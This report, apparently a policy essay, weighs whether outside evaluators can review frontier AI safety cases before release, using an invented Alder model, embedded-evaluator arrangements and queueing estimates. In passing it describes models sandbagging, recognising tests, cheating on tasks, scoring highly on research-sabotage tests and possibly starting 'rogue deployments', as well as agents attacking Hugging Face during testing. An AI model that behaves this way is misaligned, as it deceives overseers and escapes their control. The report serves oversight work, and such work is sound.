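The developer must then justify the proxies, by experiment or with expert opinion. This justification is one of the weakest parts of any such argument. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested.

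The test conditions also depend on the attacker. An experiment with volunteers shows how much the model helps an amateur, while automated tests show what a skilled attacker could achieve by building the model into software that works by itself.

Finally, the developer presents the results, with evidence that the testers got the best performance they could from the model. The testers should try different prompts and tools, and fine-tune the model, until further effort brings little improvement. An independent reviewer should read the test records. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of the time. Evaluators have since found that models often recognise tests, so a developer would now need stronger evidence that its model isn't sandbagging.

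The template lists known objections, called defeaters, beside the claims they challenge. One is that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Another is that a hostile government might have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators do. Once an objection is in the template, every later developer has to answer it, and reviewers do not have to rediscover it.

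### An invented model and its successor

An imaginary developer wants to show that its new model, Alder 1, cannot help an amateur attack a water company. The tests contain 40 tasks on finding software flaws and 30 on exploiting them. Apprentice security professionals working without AI solve an average of 14 of the first set and 9 of the second. Attackers may get better tools after the release, so the developer and the assessor set the model's limits below those averages, at 10 and 6. Alder 1 solves 5 and 2, well below both limits. Its successor, Alder 2, solves 8 and 4.

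The table estimates the work for each model in working days. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part of the safety case | Alder 1 | Alder 2 | What the developer does for Alder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim and setting | 3 | 1 | Reuses it after checking that the users and uses are the same |
| Attack scenarios | 15 | 3 | Reuses them after asking experts about new methods of attack |
| Monitoring and emergency plans | 8 | 1 | Reuses them |
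| Tasks, human scores and limits | 25 | 4 | Reuses most of them and replaces tasks that have leaked |
| Test software and prompts | 10 | 3 | Updates them with the best current tools |
| Final tests, including fine-tuning | 12 | 12 | Repeats them all |
| Independent review | 10 | 7 | Has the assessor review the new results and the changed parts |
| Total | 83 | 31 | |

The template saves 52 days of work on Alder 2, or 63%, but shortens the wait after training by only three days. The developer can complete the first five rows during training for either model, which leaves 22 working days for Alder 1 and 19 for Alder 2. If the developer started only when Alder 1 was finished and did everything in sequence, the wait would be 83 working days. Starting early therefore saves most of the waiting time, and the template reduces the work enough for the developer to start early on every release.

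Nineteen working days is just under four weeks, which would fit within OpenAI's average release interval of 57 days. The time for review is the least certain figure. METR's first assessment of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 took about ten working days, but revisions and publication took about another ten. The table also covers only cyberattacks. The developer would need separate arguments for other risks, though different teams could work on them in parallel.

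### When the model is too capable

Suppose the next model, Alder 3, solves 17 and 12 of the tasks. It exceeds both limits and does better than the apprentices. The attack scenarios still apply, but the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the skill to help with them.

Goemans and colleagues mention two other kinds of argument a developer can make. A control argument is that existing safeguards prevent the model from doing the harmful thing, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could do it but consistently behaves well. For Alder 3, the developer would probably try to show that its safeguards stop amateurs from getting dangerous help. It would need evidence on how often users get around the model's refusals, whether banned users can open new accounts, and how quickly staff notice an attack.

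If gathering that evidence took 50 working days, the developer would overrun a typical release interval by almost two weeks. It might also find the safeguards inadequate and have to build better ones. If the developer waited for the final test results, it could not start any of this work until a few weeks before the planned launch.

A warning level below the limit would give the developer more time. If the developer and the assessor had set the warning at 7 flaw-finding tasks, they would have known to prepare a safeguards argument while Alder 3 was training, because Alder 2 scored 8. Tests on checkpoints could provide another warning.

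GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, have already passed this point. The template may still suit smaller models, but it is least useful for models like these, which most need a review.

Templates for other arguments could help with more capable models. Apollo Research has proposed four claims that it thinks every safety case about scheming must make. Apollo is also about to assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward the model for working against its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A developer can set out claims like these before training, and some of the evidence for them has to come from training. These claims concern a model that acts against its developer, so a safety case about human hackers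 would need different ones.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who object to safety cases that start too late, also criticise this template. They point out that it gives evidence for its claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

Proof that a company monitors for new attacks shows, at best, that the company would notice one, not that the model couldn't be used to carry it out. Goemans and colleagues warn that the harm might happen faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong reasons not to take a product off the market. A developer could instead claim that it would detect and stop a new kind of attack before the attack did unacceptable harm, and support this more modest claim with an argument about response times.

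A wider objection is to using templates as rules. Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal by other AI researchers to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. A developer that filled in last year's template without asking whether the scenarios still made sense would be practising paper safety.

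The proposed alternative starts with identifying hazards and continues throughout the system's life. For weapons-related knowledge, a developer would first consider what the model learns from its training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and make someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The safety case records these decisions and the reasons for them.

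In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called their safety case template a proof of concept and wrote that it does not guarantee safety. They focused on the decision to release a model, but said that developers also need assurance about earlier decisions, such as whether to train it at all.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the critics. OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing, so a safety case that applied only from release would not have covered it. But early evaluation plans can address some of the criticism, because a developer that tests checkpoints against agreed limits can still change the training if a result is bad.

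### Checklists and checkpoints

Evaluators already prepare some of their questions in advance. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that OpenAI had not trained the model in ways that might teach it to hide information in its reasoning.

An evaluator can write a checklist of questions about a model's training before it sees the model, and reuse most of it next time. The developer can answer quickly, since its staff should already know how they trained the model. But a quick answer may be wrong, as METR found when it asked Anthropic about Opus 4's training. The checklist should therefore ask for the evidence behind the most important answers.

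Testing a checkpoint also gives evaluators an earlier start. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.3-Codex that was representative of the released model. Apollo found that the model scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, higher than the human scores used for comparison.

Early access is of limited use if the tests no longer work, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6. Near-perfect scores are also a warning, because they don't leave much room to measure further improvement. An evaluation plan should specify when evaluators will replace a test and allow time to build the new one.

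### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these evaluators as able to watch models being developed, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees.

Anthropic moved faster. On 15 October, 33 days after its chief executive proposed the idea, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove certain categories of information. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to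 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrower reviews and need permission to publish them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after that announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

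OpenAI took longer: its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is dated 16 November, 65 days after its chief executive made the pledge and one day before the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. It names four assessors, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The details below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

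| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | It covers less than METR had proposed |
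| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

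These pilots are not designed to review each release on time. Apollo's four months are about twice OpenAI's average interval between releases. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so it could not warn the public about one before its launch. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might be able to use them sooner. Transluce will also see OpenAI's safety case documents, so an outside body will be able to compare the company's arguments with its tests.

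The negotiations took longer than OpenAI's average release interval. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, described outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. A standing agreement would let a developer and its evaluators negotiate once and use the same terms for each new model.

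### Training to the agreed tests

A developer that knows the tests in advance may train its model to produce the results it wants. The model might learn to behave well only in situations like the alignment test. For an inability argument, the developer wants a low score, so it might train the model to fail or refuse the tested tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. The developer might also train on the tests by accident, for example if test questions end up in the training data.

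The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on the subject, format and scoring of a test but keeping the questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which keeps prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a system in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In another case, the secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, so secrecy need not make the testing itself much slower.

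The developer cannot check secret tests for faulty tasks like those METR found in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A second evaluator could check the tasks before the test, and the developer could see any disputed ones afterwards, once the evaluators had retired them.

### Keeping reviewers independent

An evaluator who helps design a safety case may find it hard to reject the result, and may also depend on the developer for access and future work. One solution is to have one person help write the plan and another, preferably from a different organisation, judge the finished case.

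Financial ties can also create a conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only expenses such as computing, equipment and office space.

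Even an unpaid evaluator can lack independence if the developer controls whom it may hire or speak to. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle a company's most valuable secrets, but an outside body could hear appeals so that the company could not quietly exclude a critic. Transluce can currently take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board committee.

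Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Tomek Korbak, co-wrote the cyber inability template. OpenAI disputes their account and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. Clear written rules on what staff can share would help both sides.

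Developers and evaluators should also agree in advance when findings can be published. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But a long delay for a finding that a model is unsafe to release could push publication past the launch, so the plan should treat the two differently.

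### Using AI to write and check safety cases

A language model could speed up the paperwork by putting new results into a template, finding claims that lack evidence and listing where the new model differs from the old one. In the Alder example, however, much of this work would happen before the final tests, when it does not delay the release. AI would shorten the wait more by helping the assessor, who has to read the results after the tests finish.

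The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that relying on AI agents for this work is risky. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators and a critic of safety cases, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. He did not give an error rate, and investigating an incident is different from checking a structured argument, but an assessor would also have long records to review and little time.

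Even a fairly accurate checker could leave people a lot of work. If a safety case had 100 links between claims and evidence, five of them faulty, a checker that caught 80% of the faulty links and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones would flag 23 links, only four of them faulty. A human assessor could review those 23 quickly, but would miss the fifth faulty link unless someone also read the other 77. Missing it would be a serious error if it supported the main safety claim, despite the time saved.

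A model that checks a safety case may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, especially if both come from the same developer. The risk is greater if a model helps to assess itself, as Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic's staff used it to debug the software used to test it.

Researchers could measure these errors using existing documents, such as Anthropic's original report on Opus 4.6 and METR's reviews of it. They could give a model the original report, count how many of METR's objections it raised, and ask specialists whether the model's other objections were valid. METR also saw private evidence, so the researchers would have to exclude any objection that depended on it. They would also need a model that had not seen METR's reviews during training, since it might otherwise repeat them.

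## What the cases have in common and whether review can keep up

A 30-day outside review could keep up with frontier releases if developers finished their models a month before launch and reviewers found nothing that took long to fix. No developer has disclosed giving an outside tester the final version of a model for that long, and nobody can know in advance what a review will find.

The table compares the cases. The times for reactors and airliners include years in which the company is still designing the product.

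| Case | What reviewers examine | Preparation before review | Review time | Is the version fixed? | What carries over | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British reactor design | A full safety case | Years | About four years; two under the new target | Yes, at set dates | One accepted design serves several sites | Yes, before construction |
| British oil platform | A full safety case | No set length | 180 days | The case must match the platform | Unchanged parts; changes take 90 days | Yes |
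| EU train | Certificates and reports from independent bodies | No set length | Four months | Yes, one type | Further trains of that type take one month | Yes |
| Large airliner | Compliance with detailed rules | Overlaps with review | Six to eight years | Only late in the process | Unchanged parts; big changes still take five to six years | Yes |
| Car software under UN rules | The maker's update process | One impact analysis per update | None for most updates | Yes, each version | Approvals that the update does not affect | Only if it affects an approval |
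| US medical device with a change plan | The device and its planned updates | No set length | 90 to 320 days | Yes, apart from planned updates | Planned updates need no new review | Yes, the first time |
| Outside tests of frontier models | A few kinds of risk | Often a ready-made set of tests | Three working days to four weeks | Often not | Tests and earlier results | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | One risk argument | About 90 days for the first draft | 29 to 69 days | Yes, the model was already public | Knowledge from earlier reviews | No |
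| EU code of practice | The developer's own risk assessment | At least 20 business days of testing, as a guide | No set time | Not during testing | Lighter tests for "similarly safe" models | Not for the regulator |
| US federal window | Cyber capabilities | Not public | Up to 30 days | Not public | Not public | Partners wait if the developer takes part |

Authorities that assess oil platforms and trains take four to six months to decide once they have a finished file. That is a better guide than the four years of a reactor assessment to how long an assessor might need for a complete AI safety case. The gap between AI and the older industries is therefore smaller than it first appears, though four months is still about twice OpenAI's average release interval of 57 days.

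In each of the older industries, an authority can refuse permission before the product goes into use. No outside reviewer has that power under the AI arrangements, so reviewers of frontier models have had to fit their work around launch dates.

### Delay and workload

Hiring more assessors lets a body review more models at once, but a 30-day review still delays each finished model by 30 days.

The average number of models under review at any time is the length of a review divided by the release interval. This follows from Little's law, a result in queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961. At OpenAI's release interval of 57 days, a 30-day review would mean an average of about half a model under review at a time, and a four-year review would mean about 26.

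The table extends this to five developers releasing at OpenAI's pace. The last column assumes that one release in three has a new base model and needs a full review. It also assumes that the others reuse enough evidence to need only half the review time, as a modified oil platform does. Two of OpenAI's six top releases in 2026 appear to have had new base models.

| Length of a full review | One developer | Five developers | Five developers, with reuse |
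|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 180 days | 3.2 | 16 | 11 |
| Two years | 13 | 64 | 43 |
| Four years | 26 | 128 | 85 |

An assessor with enough staff could in principle handle the workload in any row of this table. But if each review took four years, OpenAI would have finished 25 more top models before it got a verdict on the first. Reuse reduces the workload by a third, but new base models, which most need scrutiny, would still have to wait for a full review.

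### Repairs, clusters and slow tests

Little's law uses averages, and the average review time must include repairs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If a 30-day review led to a 50-day repair and then a second 30-day review, the model would take 110 days to clear review, nearly twice OpenAI's average interval. If one model in four needed this, the average time would rise from 30 days to 50, and the five developers would have 4.4 models under review or repair instead of 2.6.

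Launches also cluster. Three review teams would be enough for an average of 2.6 models, but in November three companies released six models in ten days. If all six had reached the assessor on the same day, three would have waited 30 days for a team to become free and received their verdicts after 60 days. An assessor can avoid such queues by keeping spare teams, which have less to do in quiet months, or by booking review slots in advance, if developers keep to their dates.

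Some tests take a long time no matter how many people work on them. To find out how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it, so a month-long task takes at least a month to calibrate. Evaluators can calibrate tasks before the model arrives, but the model may then need days for a single attempt. Stopping an attempt early to save time or money can make a model look safer than it is. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

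### Reviewers' staff, budgets and output

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is much larger than any of the bodies that test frontier models, and it assesses far fewer products.

| Body | Staff | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | 658 on average in 2025/26 | £99.6 million of charged work, including £18.1 million on reactor design assessment | Three reactor designs under assessment during the year |
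| UK AISI | About 100 | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 |
| CAISI | Unclear | $10 million or $15 million a year | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 |
| METR | About 35 | About $71 million committed over six months | Five reviews and investigations involving developers, March to August 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Unclear | Unclear | Requests for information to about ten companies in August 2026 |

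The nuclear figures, from ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), work out at about £6 million a year for each design. If ONR's staff divided their time in the same proportions as its costs, about 120 of them worked on design assessment, or 40 per design. This is a rough estimate, because the costs include more than staff and two of the three designs finished their assessments during the year.

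AISI's £240 million is part of the 2026–27 to 2029–30 research budget of DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. That averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million in Mint's *AI oversight*. The extra £120 million was part of a package announced days before the national budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's staff also do research, advise the government and build testing tools, so only part of this money pays for testing new models.

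*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. Five developers releasing top models at OpenAI's pace would produce 32 a year, so AISI would have to double its output just to test each one once, without assessing any safety cases.

CAISI's count of more than 40 includes some unreleased models, and developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for it to test, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But CAISI also tests models that are already available, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists among its evaluations for April 2026. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many American releases CAISI could review on time.

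Estimates of CAISI's budget differ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives about $10 million for the year. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operational budget at $15 million and considers that too small for CAISI's duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has proposed giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Outsiders may also now learn less from CAISI's work. In June, US Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026).

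METR's money has grown faster than its staff. In November 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. By the following autumn it had $71 million in commitments, but according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent. METR was then advertising jobs that paid up to $503,000 a year.

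The five pieces of work in the table come from METR's *Featured Research*. They vary a lot in size. In one, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's evaluations of public models are in addition to these five.

These bodies draw on the same people, so their combined capacity is less than the sum of their separate capacities. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so when METR is busy, the AI Office could get less help.

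### The case that review can keep up

The best argument for optimism is that a 30-day review of every top model would be cheap. At ONR's rate of £6 million a year per design, each review would cost about £500,000, and reviewing all 32 models would cost £16 million a year. AI specialists cost more than nuclear inspectors, but even at five times the price, the reviews would cost £80 million a year. ONR already charges vendors for its reviews, and AI developers could easily pay too. The Star reported in May that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion.

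The staffing also looks manageable. If each model needed 40 assessors, as a reactor design seems to, reviewing five developers' models would take about 105 assessors on average, roughly as many people as AISI employs. Reviewing a cluster of six models at once would take 240. If each review took four years at the same staffing level, the total would be more than 5,000, nearly eight times ONR's workforce.

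Evaluators can work quickly when they have the right tests. The Star reported that AISI's specialists got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI also published findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it. Both tasks were narrow, but a safety case review includes many such tasks that different teams can do in parallel.

Governments could also share the work, as railway authorities do when they rely on independent bodies to check a train. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set requirements for private testing firms and that Britain's national accreditation body then certify those firms. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, so evaluators in different countries don't each have to build their own.

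This argument is convincing about the number of reviews. It assumes that 30 days is long enough, which is reasonable for an upgrade when the old tests still work and the developer prepared most of the safety case during training.

### The case that it cannot

The strongest opposing argument is that evaluators are running out of informative tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had already found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating by the model.

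Suppose the longest tasks in a test set are twice as long as the best model can complete. METR first estimated, from six years of models, that the length of task they could complete doubled about every seven months. Among recent models it has doubled about every four months, so the set would be useful for only about four months. If a replacement took six months to build, evaluators would need an average of 1.5 new sets under construction, by the same law that gives the number of models under review. That is feasible, but they would have to start each set six months early, before anyone had seen the abilities and tricks of the model it would test.

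Handing this work to AI does not yet solve the problem. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An assessor spends much of a safety case review judging arguments, so AI may speed up a developer's coding long before it speeds up the assessor's work.

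Some evidence suggests that development is accelerating. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the average release interval also halved, a 30-day review would take longer than the interval, and the five developers would have 5.3 models under review instead of 2.6. Faster development could instead lead to bigger improvements at the same intervals, which wouldn't change the workload but would make old evidence less useful.

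METR's staff worked on that assessment for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic released at least three models in that time. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. More staff might not have resolved that uncertainty.

Qualified reviewers are also hard to hire. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, according to The Star. That is well under half of METR's top advertised salary, and some AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Conflict-of-interest concerns narrow the choice further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A former OpenAI and Anthropic employee gave up Anthropic shares to become director of CAISI. He was pushed out after four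 days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even a well-staffed body can lose access to models. AISI cannot compel a company to provide one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report that the White House wanted models withheld until access was restored. In October, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure this access was, Britain's AI minister said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

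Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, shares some of this pessimism. She told the New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to "the institutions like governments that have to respond" kept her up at night.

Because of these problems, some reviews will end without a conclusion, as Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 did. This is most likely for the most capable models. In those cases, a fixed 30-day window is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what happens when the reviewers cannot reach a conclusion.

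### Making the schedule wait

Both arguments rely on a fixed release interval, but developers choose that interval. Oil companies don't expect HSE to assess a platform faster because a competitor has just opened one. If a safety case for a frontier model takes 90 days to review, a developer can release a top model every 90 days, or about four a year instead of six. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in September when he asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

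More time before release would help software makers and website operators as well as reviewers. On 22 October, according to The Straits Times, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Fixing such flaws takes time, however quickly evaluators review a model.

A rule that applied to every developer could reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, but a delay would still hold back useful products. That is harder to justify for a minor upgrade than for a new flagship model. A reasonable compromise would be to let most upgrades go ahead after a short review, and hold a release when the base model is new, the tests no longer work or the reviewers find a serious problem.

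Delaying a model's public release does little to reduce risks inside the company. In its first assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). That risk would remain throughout the review if developers kept using each new model internally. For the most capable models, the assessor would need to finish at least part of its work before the company's staff started using them widely.
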